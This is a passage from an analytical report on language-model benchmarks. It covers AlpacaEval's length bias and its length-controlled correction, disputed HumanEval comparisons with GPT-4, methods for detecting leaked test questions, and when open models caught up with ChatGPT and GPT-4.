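In June 2023, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AlpacaEval win rates and the number of distinct tokens in the answers, which was the first strong evidence of the problem. Six of their models, all tuned from the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, show the pattern. The second column gives the average length, in tokens, of the answers in the training data.

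| Training data | Length of training answers | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 (academic tasks) | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Worked solutions | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca's requests, answered by GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

The model with the best MMLU score has the lowest win rate, and the model best at arithmetic has the second lowest. Wang and colleagues did not think GPT-4 was judging answers by token count alone. A correlation like this can't show whether they were right, since a model trained on short academic answers might also be worse at conversation in other ways.

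In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test by changing only the length of a model's answers. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a new version in which GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, was both the opponent and the judge. By definition, GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own stored answers. It scored 64.3% when told to "answer with as much detail as possible", and 22.9% when told to be as concise as it could without leaving out anything necessary.

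That is a swing of about 310 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B in the Arena's June 2023 table, and it came from changing one sentence in the prompt. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% when asked for brief answers to 24.4% when asked for detailed ones, enough to overtake GPT-4 Turbo when it was asked to be brief. The detailed answers may deserve some of this advantage, because a very short answer can leave out something useful, but hardly all of it.

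### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues decided to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, the opponent b and a request x, it predicts

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh((ℓ_m − ℓ_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ],

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

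The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the two models. It works like a rating gap.

The second term is the effect of length. ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of ℓ_m − ℓ_b. Dividing by s puts the differences in length on a common scale. The tanh flattens out, so each further increase in length adds less. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a difference of two gives 0.96, about a quarter more. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length.

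The third term accounts for the difficulty of the request. γ_x measures how hard the request is for the opponent, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty matters to the pair of models. The term does not depend on length, but it makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the corrected score, Dubois and colleagues set ℓ_m equal to ℓ_b. The length term becomes tanh(0), which is zero, and what remains is

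length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over the 805 requests of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ].

In a made-up example, a model is somewhat weaker than its opponent, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4. Its answers are one standard deviation longer, φ_m is 0.8, and the request is of average difficulty, so the third term is zero. The length term adds 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which brings the sum to 0.21 and the predicted win rate to 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the weaker model's predicted lead came from the length of its answers.

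The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, since a model scores 50% against itself and two models' scores against each other add up to 100%. Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each request from all the models together, then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model would not change the scores of older ones.

Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against a way to game the corrected score. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except the good ones that are about as long as the opponent's. The short answers would lose, but the regression would attribute those losses to length, and the corrected score would treat the model as if all its answers were like the good ones. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps φ_m small, so that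 the regression attributes losses to the model first. The penalty reduced the gain but did not eliminate it, and the altered answers still scored 12.2%.

### What the correction changed

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether it was told to be brief or detailed, a spread of about 70 Elo points instead of 310. Dubois and colleagues recalculated the main leaderboard in March 2024, and the correction mostly helped proprietary models because they tended to write less. Lengths are in characters.

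| Model | Average length | Uncorrected win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the opponent) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel's tuned Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual AI's tuned Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
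| Yi-34B-Chat, tuned with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

Before the correction for length, three tuned open models had about twice the win rate of GPT-4's June 2023 version. Afterwards, GPT-4 was level with the best of them. Dubois and colleagues thought the open models' losses were consistent with developers exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, although they had no direct evidence of intent. Training on the preferences of a judge that favors long answers will produce long answers even if developers don't intend it.

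Guanaco-13B fell twelve places because the models around it rose, while its own score barely changed. It lost almost every comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, so length could make little difference to its score.

The correction also affects the older claims about ChatGPT. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval* reproduces 41 rows of the leaderboard from July 2024. Vicuna-33B led ChatGPT's March 2023 version by 12.7% to 9.6% before the correction but trailed it by 17.6% to 18.1% afterward, which is close to the near-tie in the Arena votes.

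There seems to be no published length-controlled score for Xwin-LM. Ni and colleagues gave only the original kind of win rate in May 2024, and Klu's copy has no Xwin row. Scores for similar models suggest how it would have done. Tülu 2, another 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2 and trained with DPO, had scored 92.9% on the original AlpacaEval. On the new version, its uncorrected win rate was 16.0%, just above the 15.8% of GPT-4's June version. After correction for length, it scored 21.2%, behind both GPT-4 at 30.2% and ChatGPT's June version at 22.7%. Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 92.7% on the original test and 14.7% on the new one after correction. Xwin was probably somewhat better than both on this kind of request, but it would have needed an exceptional result to stay above GPT-4.

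Dubois and colleagues argued for the new score mainly because it agreed better with people. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is not quite certain with so few models (p = 0.07), and they compared several corrections before recommending this one. Still, the result is encouraging, and slightly surprising because Arena voters like longer answers too. Apparently length had come to help models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard more than it would have with human voters.

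A correlation of 0.98 across models of very different quality still doesn't mean that the score can separate two close ones.

### What the correction left alone

The assumption of equal length, which Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation, sometimes makes little sense. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for which a few sentences or several pages could be right, depending on who is asking and where they will read the answer. Its tests instead state a word limit in the request and count any answer over the limit as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit almost half the time. Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it in 10% of cases and had a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo, partly for that reason. These tests treat following a length instruction as a skill, which a regression that removes the effect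 of length can't measure.

Strong models had bunched together near 95% against text-davinci-003. When AlpacaEval 2.0 changed the opponent to GPT-4 Turbo, weak models bunched near the bottom instead, with Guanaco-13B at 3.0% and Guanaco-7B at 2.9%. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) moved its AlpacaEval 2.0 results to an appendix because the models it compared were too close together to rank. It also repeated a warning from the AlpacaEval team that the corrected score may favour models tuned on GPT-4's answers.

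Small tuned models soon passed GPT-4 again, this time on the corrected score. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) reproduces the leaderboard of 22 May 2024, on which an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 tuned with SimPO scored 44.7% and the 7-billion-parameter Storm-7B scored 48.9%. GPT-4 scored 38.1%, and Meta's own 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant scored 34.4%. By December, a tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had reached 76.7%, compared with the 57.5% that Klu records for GPT-4o.

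Length doesn't explain these results. Correcting for it raised the SimPO model's score, which had been 40.5%, and hardly changed Gemma's. When a 9-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o by 19 points, the more likely explanation is that it has learned other traits that the judge scores highly. The small models may instead have written better answers to simple requests, since answering "good evening" in French doesn't take a large model.

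In October 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed that a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every request, could get a high win rate. Klu lists it at 86.46% after the length correction, higher than any real model on the leaderboard. The researchers designed that answer to fool the judge, so the result isn't evidence that other entrants cheated. It does mean that a high score alone can't establish that a model has answered the questions.

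### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept using AlpacaEval. In August 2025, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* still called AlpacaEval 2.0 a leading benchmark and reported length-controlled win rates because these agreed best with the Arena. Wizwand, a site that tracks published scores, lists results from as late as March 2026 for small models built on the original LLaMA.

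AlpacaEval is out of date as a ranking of current assistants. Klu noted in October 2026 that nobody had updated the official leaderboard since 27 December 2024, so it includes no frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but scores from a different judge aren't comparable with the old ones. Not everyone who runs the test gets the corrected score, either. The testing toolkit EvalScope offers AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as opponent and judge but, according to its documentation, *alpaca eval*, does not support the length-controlled win rate.

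## August 2023 to 2024: coding and exam scores, and tests for leaked questions

AlpacaEval scores depended on which answers GPT-4 picked. On HumanEval, a program runs each solution and checks the output, so a long or confident answer gains nothing. In August 2023, two teams announced on consecutive days that open models had beaten GPT-4 on HumanEval. Both compared their models with the score OpenAI had published for GPT-4 five months earlier, but by August GPT-4 was scoring much higher.

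### GPT-4's old score and its new one

Meta released Code Llama, a family of Llama 2 models trained further on code, on 24 August 2023. The startup Phind tuned two 34-billion-parameter versions on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions, which took three hours on 32 graphics processors. Phind's *Beating GPT-4 on HumanEval with a fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B* (rushingcreek, 2023) reported that the tuned models solved 67.6% and 69.5% of the HumanEval test problems at the first attempt. Meta's versions had solved 48.8% and 53.7%, and GPT-4 had solved 67%.

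HumanEval has only 164 problems. Phind's models solved 111 and 114 of them, and GPT-4 solved 110. A score near 67% on a test this small has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the result was a tie even with the GPT-4 score that Phind chose.

A day later the WizardLM team released WizardCoder-34B, also tuned from Code Llama. The description page, *WizardCoder-Python-34B-V1.0* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), put the model at 73.2%, ahead of GPT-4, with the date "2023/03/15" in brackets after GPT-4's name. A note on the same page gave GPT-4 two scores, 67.0% from OpenAI's March report and 82.0% from the team's own test of the version in service on 26 August.

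The note also gave two scores for ChatGPT, an old one of 48.1% and a new one of 72.5%. In the summary, the team compared WizardCoder with ChatGPT's new score but with GPT-4's old one. On the new scores for both, WizardCoder was level with ChatGPT and 9 points behind GPT-4.

Two outside tests also put GPT-4 far above 67%. Owen Colegrove ran one, which leehanchung (2023) reproduced in *data leakage in wizard coder*. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) ran the other in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*

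| Who ran the test | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | WizardCoder-34B | Phind-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | 67.0 | 48.1 | – | – |
| WizardLM, August 2023 | 82.0 | 72.5 | 73.2 | – |
| Colegrove | 84.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 88.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.3 |

The open models beat GPT-4 only in comparison with the first row. Wherever one tester ran both, they were 9 to 17 points behind.

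Phind knew about the higher scores but rejected them. rushingcreek argued that nobody had concrete evidence that GPT-4 had improved at coding, and that the newer scores lacked the contamination analysis behind OpenAI's figure. The second point is fair, since leaked questions could account for some of the rise. But Phind could have tested GPT-4 on the 164 problems itself, as WizardLM did. A programmer choosing a model in August would also have been using the August version of GPT-4, whatever had changed since March.

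Some reports soon left out the date of GPT-4's 67% score. Phind's blog post, as copied in *Introducing CodeLlama-34B*, attributed the 67% to OpenAI's March report, but Phind's page for the model states only that GPT-4 "achieves 67%". An update to The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark* added the 82%. The following January, The Decoder's *Code Llama 2* reported that Meta's new 70-billion-parameter version, at 67.8%, was just ahead of GPT-4, but this was true only of GPT-4's March score.

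WizardLM claimed less over time. The abstract of the *WizardCoder* conference paper describes the 34-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score as comparable to ChatGPT's and doesn't mention GPT-4.

### Why matching text misses leaked questions

HumanEval had been public since 2021, so its problems could easily have been among Phind's 80,000 training examples. Phind checked using OpenAI's method, which searches the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each test problem, and found no matches.

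That check is weak, because if the training data held a word-for-word copy of half a problem, all three pieces would miss it at least one time in eight. Rewording the problem defeats the check altogether. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a GSM8K question in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The calculation is still (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18, but the new wording contains no 50-character piece of the original.

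Phind also pointed out, as reassurance, that its examples were instructions with answers, while HumanEval gives the start of a function for the model to complete. That difference makes a text search for leaked questions less useful, because the same task in a different format shares hardly any text. For example, one HumanEval problem is to write a function called `sum_to_n` that adds the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, contains a request for code that does the same thing, with different wording and a different function name.

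Yang and colleagues tested how much training on reworded test questions could raise a model's score. They had a strong language model paraphrase the questions, and paraphrase again any that a text search still matched to the originals. They then trained a separate 13-billion-parameter model on the paraphrases of each test and gave it the original questions. The GPT-4 scores below for MMLU and GSM8K come from Wang and colleagues' Tülu study.

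| Test | Before training | After training on reworded questions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 92.5 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 67.0 (March) |

For HumanEval, Yang and colleagues used the old GPT-4 score too. Against WizardLM's 82.0% their model would have just missed.

Training on translated MMLU questions raised scores almost as much as training on paraphrased ones. A model trained on the questions in Chinese scored 80.9% on the English originals. Translation helped less in coding, where training on solutions in C raised the score on HumanEval, which requires Python, only from 36.0% to 48.2%.

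The researchers' own blog post, LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!* (2023), begins with a mock announcement of a 13-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-4's scores. The announcement says that "to ensure result validity" the team followed OpenAI's decontamination method and found no contamination. Phind had written nearly the same thing in August.

The experiment was deliberately extreme, since the models were trained on whole tests, 16 times over in the case of MMLU. It shows that a model can match GPT-4's score and pass the text search without having become much more capable, but not that Phind or WizardLM had been trained on reworded questions.

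Yang and colleagues therefore searched some real training sets with a better detector. For each test question, the detector finds the training examples closest in meaning, then uses GPT-4 to judge whether any of them is a rewording. It flagged 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems as having rewordings in CodeAlpaca, which was part of the Tülu mixture, and 26 as having them in a sample of StarCoder-Data, a large collection of code used to train base models. Many HumanEval tasks are so basic that a programming course would include them anyway, so such overlap needn't be anyone's fault, but it can still raise the score.

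The detector also flagged 13 problems in Evol-Instruct-Code, a dataset whose name suggests it was made with WizardCoder's method. If WizardCoder's training data was similar, and the model would have failed all 13 without the leak, the leak raised its score by 8 points. That would account for its 6-point lead over the March GPT-4, but not for its gain of 19 points or more over Code Llama.

WizardCoder had a subtler kind of leak. Its team had a language model rewrite programming tasks into harder ones and answer them, then trained on the results. The team repeated this for several rounds, tested on HumanEval after each, and stopped when the score peaked, so the final score comes from a test already used to choose the model. leehanchung calls this intentional data leakage. That seems too strong, because choosing the best of a few rounds probably adds only a few points.

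### More test cases for the same problems

HumanEval runs each solution on fewer than ten inputs on average, so faulty programs can pass. Liu and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT had to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. Its program sorted them, then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The program still passed every original test.

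Liu and colleagues built a stricter version called HumanEval+ to catch such mistakes. They had ChatGPT write about 30 tricky inputs per problem, altered these automatically to get around a thousand more, and compared each program's output with that of a correct solution. They had to rewrite the official solutions first, because 18 of the 164 contained faults.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop |
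|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| Phind-34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 |
| WizardCoder-34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 9.1 |

GPT-4's score dropped the most, but it still led by 9 points. Both tuned models moved ahead of ChatGPT, though WizardCoder led by only two problems, and only when the models always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled their answers with some randomness, WizardCoder scored 54.5% on the stricter test and ChatGPT 62.5%, while Phind's model stayed at 67.0%. The evidence for having matched ChatGPT was therefore stronger for Phind's model than for WizardCoder.

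HumanEval+ can't settle whether questions had leaked, because a model that has memorised a correct solution will pass the extra tests too.

### Problems newer than the models

Colegrove had also tested the models on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. In one of his two sets, GPT-4 solved 88% of the easy problems, ChatGPT 80%, WizardCoder 68% and Code Llama 53%. On the medium problems, they solved 21%, 16%, 9% and 3% respectively. WizardCoder, which had beaten ChatGPT by 8 points in his HumanEval test, trailed it on LeetCode but did clearly better than Code Llama, the model it was built from. Many LeetCode problems are online with solutions, so the OpenAI models could have been trained on some of them.

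To deal with leaked questions, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from 511 problems set in programming contests between May 2023 and May 2024, so that they could test each model on problems published after its training ended. For their main comparison they used only problems from September 2023 onwards, which were published too late to be in Phind's August training run.

A Phind model solved 21% of these problems, which could not have leaked, at the first attempt. GPT-4 Turbo solved about 40%, judging by its reported lead over another model. Tuning had nearly doubled the Phind model's score, raising it 9.5 points above that of its Code Llama base. The tuning had therefore improved the model's actual programming ability, but not enough to match GPT-4.

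Base models and proprietary models did about as well on the easy contest problems as on HumanEval+, but many tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. The smallest DeepSeek coding assistant, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. Jain and colleagues suspected overfitting to HumanEval, meaning that training had suited the models to that test in particular. They also suggested that the tuning data was too narrow, which would produce the same gap without any leaked questions.

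A drop in scores at a particular date is better evidence of leakage. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, when the company released its models. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large, even with only about 18 problems a month. GPT-4o, a proprietary model, also did worse on problems published after its training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no such drop.

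### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Contest problems differ from HumanEval's in difficulty as well as date. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to change only the questions. They paid people to write 1,205 new school arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, with the same range of steps and answer sizes as GSM8K. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved slightly more of the new problems than the old in 15 minutes. The researchers kept GSM1k private so that developers could not train on it. People were still comparing models on public and private tests in 2026.

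The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The last column shows the change when Zhang and colleagues switched to a prompt with worked examples that did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | −6.4 | −4.2 |
| Phind-34B, version 2 | 41.9 | 37.0 | −4.9 | −1.4 |
| Xwin-Math-70B | 80.6 | 77.2 | −3.4 | −0.5 |
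| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0 | 63.0 | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| ChatGPT | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

The study's largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese chat model. For most models, chance could produce a difference of up to about 4 points. Xwin-Math-13B therefore did score lower on the new questions, but the evidence against Phind's model largely disappears with the second prompt. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and GPT-4 did about as well on the new questions as on the old.

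None of these drops is large enough to explain a weak model appearing to match GPT-4. The largest Xwin-Math model still scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on the new questions, so an open model tuned for school arithmetic had reached ChatGPT's level, at least on that task.

### What a drop can prove

If a model does worse on new questions of equal difficulty, its old score overstated its ability. Why it did so is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of memory by calculating how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test questions:

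(1/c) × Σ log p(x_i | x_<i),

where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability of each token given the ones before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. A model that has seen a passage in training usually finds it more probable. Models with higher values did tend to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

One exception was Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model whose score dropped by 7 points although it assigned the test questions fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring model passed GSM8K's lines of reasoning to Math-Shepherd without the questions themselves. Developers can also cause a drop by choosing whichever version of a model scores best on the test, as WizardLM's developers did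 with HumanEval. The Llemma models were also exceptions, since their scores hardly dropped although their published training data included a few GSM8K questions.

A steady score doesn't prove that the training data was clean, either. A model that is good enough at arithmetic will solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. This may be true of GPT-4, but its HumanEval score deserves some suspicion because, as Yang and colleagues note, OpenAI itself reported finding a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. Phind had cited that same contamination analysis as a reason to trust the March figure.

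Outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data to see how much leaked questions helped its models' scores. The same can be true of models with downloadable weights, because a developer can publish a model without its data. Phind published its model but didn't release the 80,000 programming problems used to train it.

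## July 2023 to 2026: when and how open models reached ChatGPT's level

Open models eventually matched ChatGPT, according to the best evidence between December 2023 and April 2024, about eight to thirteen months after the Vicuna announcement. They reached the level of the original GPT-4 between April and July 2024. By then the leading companies were selling better models, so an open model could equal the ChatGPT of 2023 and still trail the best proprietary assistant available. In December 2026, open models were about three months behind the best proprietary assistants.

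### Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed commercial use. It also released Llama 2-Chat, a version it had tuned itself using examples and preference votes from paid annotators. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that earlier open models were no substitute for products like ChatGPT, but that theirs "may be a suitable substitute".

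The claim rested on a human comparison over about 4,000 prompts. Raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat in 36% of the comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. If a tie counts as half a win, Llama 2-Chat won 52%. Unlike the Koala figure, this result doesn't depend on counting ties as wins, and the comparison used fifty times as many prompts as the Guanaco vote.

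But the prompts included no coding or reasoning questions, on which open models had done badly in June. The result also depended on ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. When the researchers removed it, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%. They also found factual questions where both answers were right and the raters chose Llama 2-Chat's for its style.

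Meta also compared the untuned Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 on exams. The figures in the third column come from tests of ChatGPT that Wang's group and the WizardLM team ran later in 2023.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5, as Meta listed it | ChatGPT, as others measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 70.0 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 57.1 | 76.0 |
| HumanEval | 29.9 | 48.1 | 72.5 |

Meta had taken GPT-3.5's scores from OpenAI's March report, as Phind would do with GPT-4's a month later. The choice of source hardly matters for MMLU, but switching sources turns a tie in arithmetic into a 19-point gap and more than doubles the coding gap, which Touvron and colleagues already called significant. Different prompts could explain part of the arithmetic gap, but Zhang and colleagues, who tested both models the same way, later found nearly the same difference.

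So Llama 2-Chat had probably matched ChatGPT at multiple-choice knowledge questions and, by Meta's count, at everyday conversation, but not at arithmetic or programming. In *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s*, Lambert (2024) recalled that the model "never was loved by the community" and wondered whether this was because it was too cautious or because of a mistake in training.

### A list of victories

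By the end of 2023, many open models had beaten ChatGPT on at least one task. In *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023) set out to survey every task where someone had claimed such a win. They later added Mixtral, which came out in December.

Some of the victories were large. Lemur-70B-chat, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, completed 59.7% of the household tasks in a text simulation, against ChatGPT's 41.8%, and solved twice as many hacking puzzles. It did worse than ChatGPT at tasks on simulated websites, where both failed more than nine times in ten. Gorilla, a tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, even beat GPT-4 at writing API calls, the commands one program uses to request something from another. The Berkeley researchers had also found this kind of narrow success possible. UltraLlama matched ChatGPT on a benchmark its own developers had proposed.

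A list like this can get long even if no model is ChatGPT's equal. If an open model has a 20% chance of beating ChatGPT on any one test, and its developers try 20 unrelated tests, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Readers can learn from the survey which jobs an open model could already do, but not much about whether one could replace ChatGPT in general.

Chen and colleagues compared models' general ability on broader tests. The Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023. The exam average is from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined seven tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

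| Test | Llama 2 70B Chat | Yi-34B | Mixtral | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.86 | – | 8.30 | 8.39 |
| Exam average | – | 69.4 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 13.9 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 14.1 |

The bottom row deserves little weight because Yi-34B also beat GPT-4 on that test, where GPT-4 scored 23.6, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which has a known bias toward long answers. In the other two rows, Yi-34B and Mixtral are slightly below ChatGPT.

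### Mixtral

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has eight alternative blocks of weights, and a small router picks two of them for each token. Because the model uses only some of its weights for each token, it takes less computation to run than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

It has the best claim to be the first open model at ChatGPT's general level. It still led on AlpacaEval after the correction for length, scoring 23.7% against 19.3% for ChatGPT's November 2023 version and 22.7% for the June 2023 version.

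ChatGPT itself changed slightly over this period. On MT-Bench, which is graded by GPT-4, the version in the Vicuna team's June test scored 7.94 and a later one scored 8.39. Mixtral scored between the two, so at least by this measure it had passed the ChatGPT that the spring claims were about and was practically level with the later version.

Arithmetic again tells against parity. On Zhang and colleagues' private school problems, Mixtral was 12 points behind ChatGPT.

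Lambert thought at the time that open models were close to GPT-4 "on paper" but much less useful, mainly because their developers had much less experience training on human preferences. He also objected to comparing open models with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is a product, in which other software can check the model's words before the user sees them. An open model is only a file of weights, so a company that downloads one has to build the rest of the product.

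### July 2024 or earlier?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, gave a much later date. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, went back and ran models of the period on GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU). To combine the four, they calculated

composite = average over the four tests of 100 × (model's score ÷ best score of the period).

By this measure, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, far below the 75.7 scored by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Open models didn't close that gap until July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.

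July 2024 looks too late. SemiAnalysis ran only selected models, and its account doesn't mention Llama 3 70B, which Meta had released in April. Llama 3.1 405B beat ChatGPT by ten points, so a weaker open model could have matched ChatGPT earlier. The composite also puts early open models at a disadvantage, because half of it tests school mathematics and writing short programs, their two worst subjects.

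The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is an independent check that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The figures are from the May 2026 table, and the ranges show their uncertainty.

| Model | Released | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 99.6 | 95.4–103.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.1 | 109.1–116.8 |
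| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.4 | 114.5–121.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 117.7 | 114.6–121.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | November 2023 version | 117.9 | 110.2–122.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 122.7 | 120.5–126.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 version | 126.0 | 121.5–134.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | 126.5–133.6 |

On this index, Yi-34B and Mixtral are level with ChatGPT, and Llama 3 70B is clearly ahead. Llama 2 might have been level too, because ChatGPT's range is so wide. The January 2024 version of ChatGPT scores only 114.2, one point above Llama 2. The index alone isn't enough to decide whether Llama 2 matched ChatGPT, but together with Llama 2's results in arithmetic and coding, it makes it unlikely that open models reached ChatGPT's level in July 2023.

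LLaMA-13B, which the Vicuna team started from, is at the bottom of the range, 18 points below ChatGPT, and the two ranges don't overlap. The spring 2023 claims could have been true of general ability only if tuning had closed that whole gap.

With Llama 3 70B, open models had clearly reached ChatGPT's level. Meta reported 93.0% on GSM8K and 81.7% on HumanEval for the tuned version, well above any score measured for ChatGPT. In the Arena ratings that *Gemma 2* (2024) reproduces, it leads ChatGPT's June 2023 version by 90 points, which corresponds to winning 63% of comparisons. It also led on exams and the composite index. December 2023 is the fairer date for when open models caught up for a user who mostly wanted conversation and general knowledge, and April 2024 for one who also needed math and code.

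Open models took a little longer to match GPT-4. In April 2024, Llama 3 70B led the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 20 Arena points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons, but trailed it on Epoch's index. By July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was ahead on the index too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when people compared the 405-billion-parameter model with the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was stronger than the original GPT-4, the difference was within the margin of error on nearly every kind of task. Meta ran this study itself, though it didn't let the teams building the model see the prompts. Xwin-LM had claimed to beat GPT-4 in September 2023, so that claim was seven to ten months early.

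Small models continued to do better in Arena votes than on exams. *Gemma 2* reports that Google's open model with 2.6 billion parameters rated 10 points above ChatGPT, and that the 9-billion-parameter version was level with the original GPT-4. On Epoch's index, the 9-billion-parameter version is more than six points below GPT-4. By votes alone, much smaller models would have counted as matching ChatGPT, for the same reasons that Guanaco-7B had been overrated a year earlier.

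### Larger and better base models

The Berkeley researchers had predicted that open assistants would catch up through better base models. On the whole they were right.

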